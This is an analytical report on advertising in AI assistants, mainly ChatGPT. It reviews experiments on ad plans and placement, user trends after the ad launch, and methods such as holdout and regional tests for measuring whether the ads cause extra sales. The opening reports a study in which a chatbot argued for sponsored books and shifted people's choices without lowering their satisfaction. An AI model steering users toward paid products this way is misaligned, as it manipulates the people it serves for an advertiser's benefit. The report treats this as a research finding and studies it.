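The chatbot's arguments affected choices far more than the position of the books did. Labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. People who used the chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search engine, even when the chatbot was steering them. Satisfaction scores, which companies often track, would therefore not have revealed the steering.

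Participants could swap their book for $1, and the researchers offered the swap again after revealing which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book then fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups where the chatbot had argued for sponsored books, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Some people evidently valued their choice less once they knew about the promotion, but most of those who kept their book the first time kept it again.

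ChatGPT's cards are closer to the second row of the table than to the last three, because OpenAI doesn't let advertisers influence the answer. Its sponsored agents could be closer to the fourth row if they argue for the business that pays for them.

### Choosing a plan, a format and a position

Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, examined whether people would choose ads over paying. They asked 306 Americans to imagine that ChatGPT was introducing new plans. When the options were a limited free plan and a $20 subscription, 66.3% chose the free plan. When the researchers added a free plan with ads and the latest model, 70.2% chose it, including more than half of the 33 participants who already paid for an AI subscription.

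The result looks encouraging for OpenAI, but the plan with ads offered a better model than the other free plan, whereas OpenAI added ads to a free plan people already had. Someone might accept ads in exchange for a better model but still resent having them added to the model they already use.

A second experiment added a $10 plan with fewer ads, which resembles ChatGPT Go. People on free plans rated it 33.9 on average, compared with 54.5 for the free plan with ads. Subscribers now preferred the $20 plan without ads, rating it 72.1 and the free plan with ads 40.4. The researchers concluded that offering two plans with ads discourages subscribers from downgrading. But participants chose one plan in the first experiment and rated every plan in the second, which may explain some of the difference.

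The other two experiments showed ads in a simulated ChatGPT screen. In the first, 208 people in Britain rated the search experience almost the same whether the ads were text, images or video, but the "video" was a still picture. In the final experiment, 228 people watched video ads they could not skip. When the ads delayed the search results, 30-second ads led to higher ratings than 6-second ones (2.46 against 2.16). When people watched the ads before or after all their searches, 6-second ads led to higher ratings (2.85 against 1.94).

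The researchers suggest that AI companies explore longer ads, but short ads that didn't interrupt a search received the highest rating. This result is a better argument for avoiding interruptions than for making ads longer. ChatGPT's ad cards don't make users wait for an answer.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested where an ad should go. The researchers took 258 conversations and placed the same ad before the answer, early in it, late in it, or after it, with and without a "Sponsored" label. People then compared the versions in pairs on six questions, giving 18,576 judgments. The researchers turned these into a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so a position that people neither favored nor avoided would score 0.25.

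With a label, people liked the ad most after the answer (0.364) and least before it (0.176). The ratio of these scores implies that, excluding ties, they would choose an ad after the answer over one before it about two times out of three. Without a label, they preferred the ad late in the answer (0.352), where it blended in with the text.

These results support OpenAI's decision to put labeled ads at the end. That position also scored highest when people were asked which ad they would click if they had to click one, so OpenAI may not have to choose between pleasing users and getting clicks. But every version contained an ad, so people couldn't say they preferred none.

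| | Where the ads appeared | Labeled | Group without ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cards | Below the answer | Always | No results published |
| Tang and colleagues | Inside the answer | In some groups | Yes |
| Salvi and colleagues | Among the recommended books | In one group of five | No |
| Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, format tests | Before the search results, or outside the searches | Not reported | No |
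| Ai and colleagues | Before, inside or after the answer | In half of the comparisons | No |

Only Tang and colleagues compared ads with no ads, and their ads were very different from OpenAI's. The experiments therefore can't show how much a labeled card below the answer changes people's trust in ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT's users after the launch

Four days before ChatGPT's ads launched in February, Fortune (2026) reported that its traffic had fallen for two months in a row before recovering somewhat in January 2026, and was still below its October 2025 peak. Anyone who simply compares growth before and after February would therefore attribute to the ads a slowdown that began before they launched.

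The largest sign of users leaving ChatGPT came 19 days after ads launched, but those users were protesting OpenAI's deal with the US Department of War. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US users uninstalled the app on February 28 at almost four times the previous day's rate. Users were also spreading the message "Cancel ChatGPT" and posting guides for moving to Claude (Fortune, 2026). At the time, only about 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had seen an ad.

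ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). Ads became far more common over the same weeks, so if they had been the main reason people deleted the app, the year-over-year increase should have grown in April instead of shrinking. Ads could still have had a smaller effect that doesn't show in these figures, because anger about the contract was presumably fading as the ads spread.

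Claude gained users during this period, but ads in ChatGPT were only one possible reason. Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign against ads in AI brought an 11% rise in daily users, and the dispute over the military contract brought more publicity three weeks later. Apptopia (2026), which tracks app use, found that Claude had been growing since late January and attributed most of the growth to product improvements and campaigns to get people to install the app. ChatGPT still lost the smallest share of its users among the assistants compared, with churn of 25% against 36% for Claude, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*.

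The American Bazaar, citing Sensor Tower data, reported that ChatGPT's market share fell from 50% in January to 46% by the end of May. ChatGPT could still have gained users over those months. If the whole market grew by 20%, for example, ChatGPT's audience would have grown by about 10%.

ChatGPT grew from 900 million weekly users in February to 1.2 billion in October, according to OpenAI. This rules out a mass departure, but ChatGPT might have grown faster without ads. The totals also include subscribers who never see ads and people in countries where ads hadn't launched yet.

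OpenAI has not published how many people switched ads off or upgraded to avoid them. Upgrades could matter more to its finances than the ads. At the August run rate, ads earned about $1 a year per weekly user, while a $20-a-month subscription brings in $240 a year. If ads led one user in 240 to upgrade, the new subscriptions would bring in about as much as all the ads. If a similar number of subscribers cancelled because they decided the free plan with ads was good enough, the loss would offset the ad revenue.

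Outside researchers could roughly estimate how ads affect use of ChatGPT by comparing countries. Ads were common in Canada by early July but almost absent in the United Kingdom. If use had grown by 8% in Canada and 10% in the United Kingdom since March, for example, ads might have reduced growth in Canada by about 2 percentage points. Other differences between the countries, such as a school holiday or a rival's marketing campaign, could produce the same gap.

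OpenAI could get a much better answer from a holdout test that compared how much people use ChatGPT rather than how much they buy. Snap runs such tests to measure how much each type of ad reduces use of its app, according to *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025). If 90% of ChatGPT users normally return the next month, OpenAI would need fewer than 60,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of half a percentage point in that rate.

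The test would also have to last long enough for people to get used to the ads or tired of them. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a 66-day experiment in which an app platform randomly varied the number of ads in its search results and kept each of about 5 million users in the same group throughout. OpenAI at first showed ads to only some eligible users. If it chose them at random, it may already have the data for a similar comparison.

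## Tests of whether the ads cause extra sales

A holdout test like Snap's can also measure sales, and it is the most direct way to find out whether ads in assistants cause extra purchases. There is little public evidence on this. For ChatGPT, it consists mainly of a measurement company's statistical estimate from May 2026 and a brief report of a test in October that omitted the size of the effect.

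### What sales reports get wrong

OpenAI says on its help page that its system chooses ads by "expected relevance and outcomes". This can put ads in front of people who were going to buy anyway, and OpenAI's sales reports tend to include those purchases.

Sales reports can also miss purchases that an ad caused. Hila Gil-Dotan, chief marketing officer of Natural Intelligence, which owns the frequent ChatGPT advertiser BestMoney, said that searches for a brand's name often get the credit for sales that AI led to (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions*).

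In August OpenAI began reporting view-through conversions, which are purchases by people who saw an ad and didn't click. It counts them for only one day after the ad appears, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads gains view-through conversions with a fixed 1-day window*. The count now includes people who saw a BestMoney ad but would have visited that afternoon anyway, and it still leaves out people who see the ad and come back a week later.

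Ad platforms' own figures can be far too high or far too low. BlueAlpha's *How to Measure Whether ChatGPT Ads Actually Drive Revenue* gives examples from the company's clients on other ad platforms. AppLovin reported a return on ad spend (ROAS) of 4.77 for the brand Cann, but BlueAlpha measured no extra sales. Meta credited its ads with 66 new subscribers to the film service MUBI, while BlueAlpha put the true number at 835. BlueAlpha sells these measurements, so it has a reason to choose dramatic cases.

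Comparing the revenue reported for two ad platforms doesn't show which platform's ads cause more extra sales. Shops earned $0.89 per visit from ChatGPT ads and $2.45 from Google search ads (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). If 70% of the Google revenue and 20% of the ChatGPT revenue would have arrived without the ads, the extra revenue per visit would be almost the same, at $0.74 for Google and $0.71 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT would still be at a disadvantage on price. Rijo calculated that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to match Google's rate of return, and the one account with a known price paid $1.72.

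On November 12 the IAB, the advertising trade body, published a scheme that sorts sales into "Human-Owned", "AI-Assisted" and "AI-Executed". This may help companies identify sales involving AI that they had credited to search or direct visits. But an assistant can help with a purchase that the customer would have made anyway, so an "AI-Assisted" sale isn't necessarily an extra sale.

### A holdout test across people

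The platform can run the cleanest test because it decides who sees each ad. For a shop that sells bicycle tires in ChatGPT, it would work like this:

1. Before the campaign starts, OpenAI randomly divides its users into an ad group and a control group. Both then contain the same mix of people who are ready to buy tires and people who aren't.
2. OpenAI runs the campaign normally in the ad group. In the control group, the system still works out when the tire ad would have won, but shows another ad and makes a note of the missed chance. Advertisers call this note a ghost ad.
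3. The shop sends OpenAI all its purchases during the test, including those that did not follow a click.
4. OpenAI matches the purchases to users and compares people who saw the ad with people who would have seen it.

Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's guide, lists ghost ads, regional tests and simpler audience holdouts as the three main test designs. A simple holdout dilutes the measured effect because it compares everyone in the two groups, including people who would never have seen the ad.

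The last step is the most prone to error. A person in the control group might see the tire ad on a second device while logged out, which makes the two groups more alike and causes the test to understate the ad's effect. OpenAI also can't match every purchase to an account. It already matches some, though, because reporting view-through conversions requires linking purchases to people who saw an ad but never clicked.

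Advertisers can run a limited test themselves. They can upload lists of customers' email addresses, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions*. A shop could split its list at random, advertise to one half and compare orders from the two groups. This would show whether the ads bring back past customers, but not whether they attract new ones.

### How many people a test needs

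Most people who see an ad buy nothing, so a test needs very large groups. Let p₁ be the purchase rate without ads and p₂ the rate with them:

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 7.85 corresponds to a test with 80% power at the 5% significance level. Such a test would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. If the ads did nothing, it would wrongly report an effect one time in twenty.

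If 0.5% of people buy without the ad and the ad raises this by a tenth, to 0.55%, the formula gives about 328,000 people per group. The control group would make about 1,640 purchases and the ad group 1,804.

| True rise on a 0.5% purchase rate | People per group | Extra purchases in the ad group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,281,000 | 320 |
| 10% | 328,000 | 164 |
| 20% | 86,000 | 86 |
| 50% | 16,000 | 39 |

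The six small ChatGPT campaigns with weak results, including those of SE Ranking and Workshop Digital, had about 271,000 impressions in total. Even if each impression had reached a different person, the six campaigns combined would have reached too few people to make up the ad group in a test designed to detect a 10% rise. None of the reports on these campaigns described a control group.

The figures in the table assume that everyone in the ad group sees the ad or, with ghost ads, that the test counts only people who saw the ad or would have seen it. In a simple holdout where a fifth of the ad group sees the ad, a 10% rise among those people is only a 2% rise across the whole group, so the test needs about 7.9 million people in each group.

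At a CPM of $25, showing one ad to each of 328,000 people costs $8,200. The companies that committed $200,000 to OpenAI's first test could therefore have paid for several tests of this size, if OpenAI had offered a holdout and shown enough ads to spend their budgets.

A test can show that ads caused extra sales without showing whether those sales were worth the cost of the ads. In the example, $8,200 of advertising produced an estimated 164 extra purchases, at an ad cost of $50 each. Allowing only for chance, the true number could be anywhere from about 49 to 279, which means each extra purchase could have cost between $29 and $167. A shop that makes $60 on an order therefore couldn't tell whether the ads had paid for themselves.

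### A holdout test across regions

An advertiser can run a regional test with its own sales records, without knowing who saw an ad. BlueAlpha recommends collecting 8 to 15 weeks of sales data for each region, then running ads in some regions and not in others for at least four weeks. Other advertising, prices and promotions should stay the same in both groups of regions.

The advertiser then estimates what it would have sold in the ad regions without the ads. Suppose the tire shop sold 2,000 tires in its ad regions and 1,600 in its control regions in the four weeks before the test. During the test, sales in the control regions rise by 5%, to 1,680. Sales in the ad regions would presumably have risen by 5% too, to 2,100, but the shop sells 2,205 tires there. It therefore estimates that the ads caused 105 extra sales. BlueAlpha uses a more elaborate model, which estimates from the earlier weeks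 how closely sales in the two groups move together.

This count includes people who saw the ad and later bought through Google, whom a click report would miss. Haus's *Geo Experiments*, a guide from a company that runs such tests, suggests using the result to correct the platform's figures. If OpenAI credits its ads with 210 sales and the test finds 105 extra sales, the shop can count each reported sale as half a sale until it tests again.

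BlueAlpha describes a common way to choose regions, which is to rank them by past sales and show the ads in the top half or so. This puts the biggest markets in the same group, so a trend in large cities could look like an effect of the ads. It is safer to pair regions with similar sales and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the ads.

### Spillover, small numbers and late purchases

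People travel between regions, so someone who lives in New Jersey, a control state, might see the tire ad while working in New York. If the ads raise sales by 9% in the ad regions and by 1% in the control regions, the test will measure a rise of only about 8%. Larger regions reduce this spillover, but there are fewer of them to compare.

The tire shop's test also has too few sales to show whether the ads had any effect. Its 105 extra sales are a 5% rise, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4% fall to a 15% rise. Ordinary differences between regions would widen the interval further. Digital Applied reports that in one dataset only a minority of tests met strict standards for how well the regions matched beforehand, and that most of the others were inconclusive however much the advertiser spent.

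Large companies can have this problem too. Gil-Dotan told The Next Web that ChatGPT ads drive more than 1% of Natural Intelligence's finance conversions. If the share is 1% and the ads caused all of those conversions, turning the ads off in half the country would lower conversions there by about 1%. The company would need about 157,000 conversions in each half to detect that drop reliably. It could make the effect easier to detect by spending far more than usual on the ads in the regions where they still run.

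Other advertising can affect the result. The ad-buying platform StackAdapt lets companies show television and display ads to people who have seen their ads in ChatGPT (Rijo, 2026, *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display*). If a company leaves this on during a regional test, most of the follow-up ads will run in the regions with ChatGPT ads, and the test will measure the combined effect of both.

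Late purchases are a particular problem for tests of ads in assistants because people often use assistants early in a decision. David Dugan, OpenAI's head of global ads solutions, gave the example of someone asking about the best time of year for a family trip to the Swiss Alps. He told reporters in June that the effect of such early ads would be "a little bit harder to measure", according to Marketing Dive. If an ad causes 100 extra bookings but only 40 come within four weeks, a four-week test misses the other 60, and the cost per extra booking appears to be 2.5 times its true value.

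Counting sales for some weeks after the ads stop helps capture delayed purchases, but it also adds random variation. The length of a test can reverse its result. Haus' *The Meta Report*, which draws on 640 experiments, found that Meta's automated campaigns did 9% better than manual ones at the midpoint of an experiment but 12% worse by the end.

### When regional tests became possible in ChatGPT

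According to BlueAlpha, advertisers could target ads only by country until May 22, 2026, when targeting by state, television market and ZIP code became available. mrktcorrect's *ChatGPT Ads Manager, the 2026 advertiser guide to OpenAI's new platform* lists only country targeting, but it seems to describe Ads Manager as it was when it opened on May 5. BlueAlpha's date is probably right, though BlueAlpha warns that some accounts may have got the feature later.

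On July 24 Search Engine Land reported that advertisers could also exclude places, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds oCPC Bidding, Geo Exclusions, and Bulk API*. This made tests simpler to set up, because a company could advertise nationwide except in a random set of states.

An advertiser that had never used ChatGPT ads could have finished a four-week test by late June, using its old sales records as the baseline. An advertiser already running them would first have had to stop for 8 to 15 weeks to follow BlueAlpha's advice, and would have finished between mid-August and early October. Advertisers have had time to complete only a few tests.

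### INCRMNTAL's claim that ChatGPT beats search

In May 2026 INCRMNTAL, a company that sells advertising measurement, published what it calls the first analysis of OpenAI's ads. Based on 30 days of campaigns, INCRMNTAL said that "LLM beats Search on incremental CPA", where CPA is the cost per action, such as a purchase. The advertisers had spent about $1 million on ChatGPT and $27 million on Google. INCRMNTAL said there were "multiple" advertisers but not how many.

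| Where the ads ran | Index of cost per incremental action (lower is cheaper) |
|---|---|
| Social media | 42 |
| Apple's app store | 51 |
| ChatGPT | 91 |
| Bing | 96 |
| Google | 101 |

ChatGPT ads cost about 10% less per incremental action than Google ads, but INCRMNTAL gave no confidence interval, so chance could explain the gap. Its headline result also depends on using Google as the baseline, since social media ads cost less than half as much per incremental action as ChatGPT ads. By these figures, an advertiser with money to move from Google would do better to try social media first.

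INCRMNTAL does not appear to have run a randomized test, since it advertises results with "no holdouts to babysit, no geo split" on its product page. It presumably estimates the ads' effect from how sales change when spending changes. That estimate can be wrong if a company raises its ChatGPT budget in the same week it launches a spring sale.

The estimate also requires a large adjustment. ChatGPT's cost per attributed conversion, such as a sign-up, was $142.68, compared with $38.76 for search. For ChatGPT to be 9% cheaper per incremental action, each of its attributed conversions must represent about four times as many incremental actions as one from search. INCRMNTAL attributes this to people being more likely to buy if they sign up after describing their problem to ChatGPT. That is plausible, but the model could also be attributing sales to ChatGPT that came from elsewhere, and INCRMNTAL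 published nothing that would let outsiders check which explanation is right.

INCRMNTAL called its ChatGPT sample "tiny", but told companies without a budget for such ads that they were "being late" and invited them to book a product demonstration. OpenAI has since named INCRMNTAL a measurement partner.

### What Lifesight and the agencies say

Lifesight was more cautious in early September, when it said it needed about six months of data to judge the ads. According to AdExchanger, the company had found that ordinary ChatGPT conversations without ads led people to a brand's site weeks or even months later, and measuring such a slow effect takes data from a long period. If Lifesight started counting when Ads Manager opened in May, the six months ended in November. Its result would still be a model's estimate and would need a holdout test to check it.

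In the same article, Monica Shukla of the agency Mile Marker said that conversational questions had been driving incremental sales for brands, but AdExchanger reported no test to support this. OpenAI's story about the software company Stream mentions a "test group", but its note lists about $10,000 in ad spending per group, so all the groups compared seem to have had ads.

### The partnerships of October 5

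In the spring, Digiday's *OpenAI builds tool to track whether ChatGPT ads convert* pointed out that OpenAI had started without the outside tools that advertisers use to check Meta's and Google's figures. In May, OpenAI's Asad Awan promised third-party measurement but had no partners or exact timeline, according to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S*. In September, the company declined to discuss its plans with AdExchanger. It named its partners on October 5, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*.

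| OpenAI's description | Companies | What the work can show |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | AppsFlyer, Triple Whale, Adjust, DV Rockerbox, Northbeam, Branch, Singular, Kochava, Airbridge, Tenjin | Which ads came before a sale |
| Full-funnel and advanced measurement | Fospha, Measured, INCRMNTAL | Estimates across several channels, which for INCRMNTAL do not use holdouts |
| Geo-based experiments | Haus, Measured, WorkMagic | Extra sales, if the regions are well matched and randomly chosen |

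Only the experiments in the last row could produce randomized evidence. OpenAI said it was partnering with the three companies "to explore" them, which is a weaker commitment than offering them to every advertiser. Sina Finance (2026) reported that they are meant to help advertisers understand the ads' causal effect. The announcement did not include a holdout test across ChatGPT's users, which OpenAI would have to run itself.

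Two of the results that OpenAI publicized with the partnerships don't show that the ads caused extra sales. Triple Whale reported that 93% of Portland Leather's visitors from ChatGPT ads were new, but this figure measures visits rather than sales. The other result, that WeightWatchers spent 15.3% less per customer than with paid search, relies on DV Rockerbox's attribution. DoubleVerify, which owns Rockerbox, did not disclose the spending, dates or number of conversions (Rijo, 2026, *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says*).

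An ad channel can have a lower cost per attributed customer but a higher cost per extra customer. If an attributed customer costs $85 through ChatGPT and $100 through search, ChatGPT looks 15% cheaper. But if the ads caused 40% of the ChatGPT purchases and 60% of the search purchases, each extra customer cost about $212 through ChatGPT and $167 through search.

The third result is the closest thing to a public holdout result for ChatGPT ads. WorkMagic found a statistically significant rise in sales for the wellness brand Dose, with 67% of the extra purchases coming from new customers. The report of the announcement doesn't give the size of the rise, the ad spending, the length of the test or how WorkMagic chose the comparison group. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be 60 extra purchases or 6,000, and Dose could have lost money on the ads either way.

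WorkMagic, which sells these tests, advertises that 98% of its tests "successfully measure lift", against an industry average of 70%. If this means that 98% find a statistically significant rise, the figure would be surprisingly high, because a test with 80% power misses one real effect in five. WorkMagic may just mean that the tests produced a usable estimate.

### Copilot, Amazon's assistant and Google's AI Mode

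Microsoft, Amazon and Google have not described a holdout test for any of their headline figures on ads in their assistants. Microsoft and Amazon have claimed incremental gains, but Microsoft's figure covers all its ad space, and Amazon's covers the assistant as a whole, not its ads.

Advertisers can't test whether ads in Copilot or AI Mode cause extra sales because they can't buy or switch off those placements separately. If a shop stops its Performance Max campaign in Ohio, its ads disappear from Bing's search pages as well as from Copilot, so a regional test measures both together. Microsoft and Google would have to run the test themselves by withholding only the ads in their assistants from a random group of users.

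Amazon's sellers have more control because they can pause individual prompts. A seller with 200 products could pause the prompts for a random 100 and compare sales between the two groups. The test would exaggerate the effect if a prompt for one tent took sales from the seller's other tents. Pausing prompts for whole product lines would reduce that problem.

### What a published result would need

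Only the platforms have some of the data needed for these tests. OpenAI knows which users could have seen an ad, which conversations matched it and who would have seen it if it had won the auction. It may already compare users who see ads with users who don't, since Dugan said in June that there had been "no degradation in user behavior" among people exposed to ads. Advertisers get only totals, so they can't reconstruct a control group from their reports.

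A company could publish a useful result without publishing any chats. For a test that compares groups of people, it would need to report the size of each group, the purchases in each, and the ad spending. Readers could then calculate the rise in purchases, its confidence interval and the cost of each extra sale. The company would also need to explain how it assigned people to groups, when it stopped counting purchases and who paid for the test. If it doesn't want rivals to see its sales, it could instead publish the percentage rise and its interval, with the cost per extra sale as a share of the average order value.

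One favorable test would not establish that the ads cause extra sales for other advertisers. If OpenAI's partners ran 50 tests of ads that had no effect, about one would probably show a statistically significant rise by chance, and OpenAI could truthfully announce that result. If the partners publicly listed every test before it began, readers would also know about the other 49.
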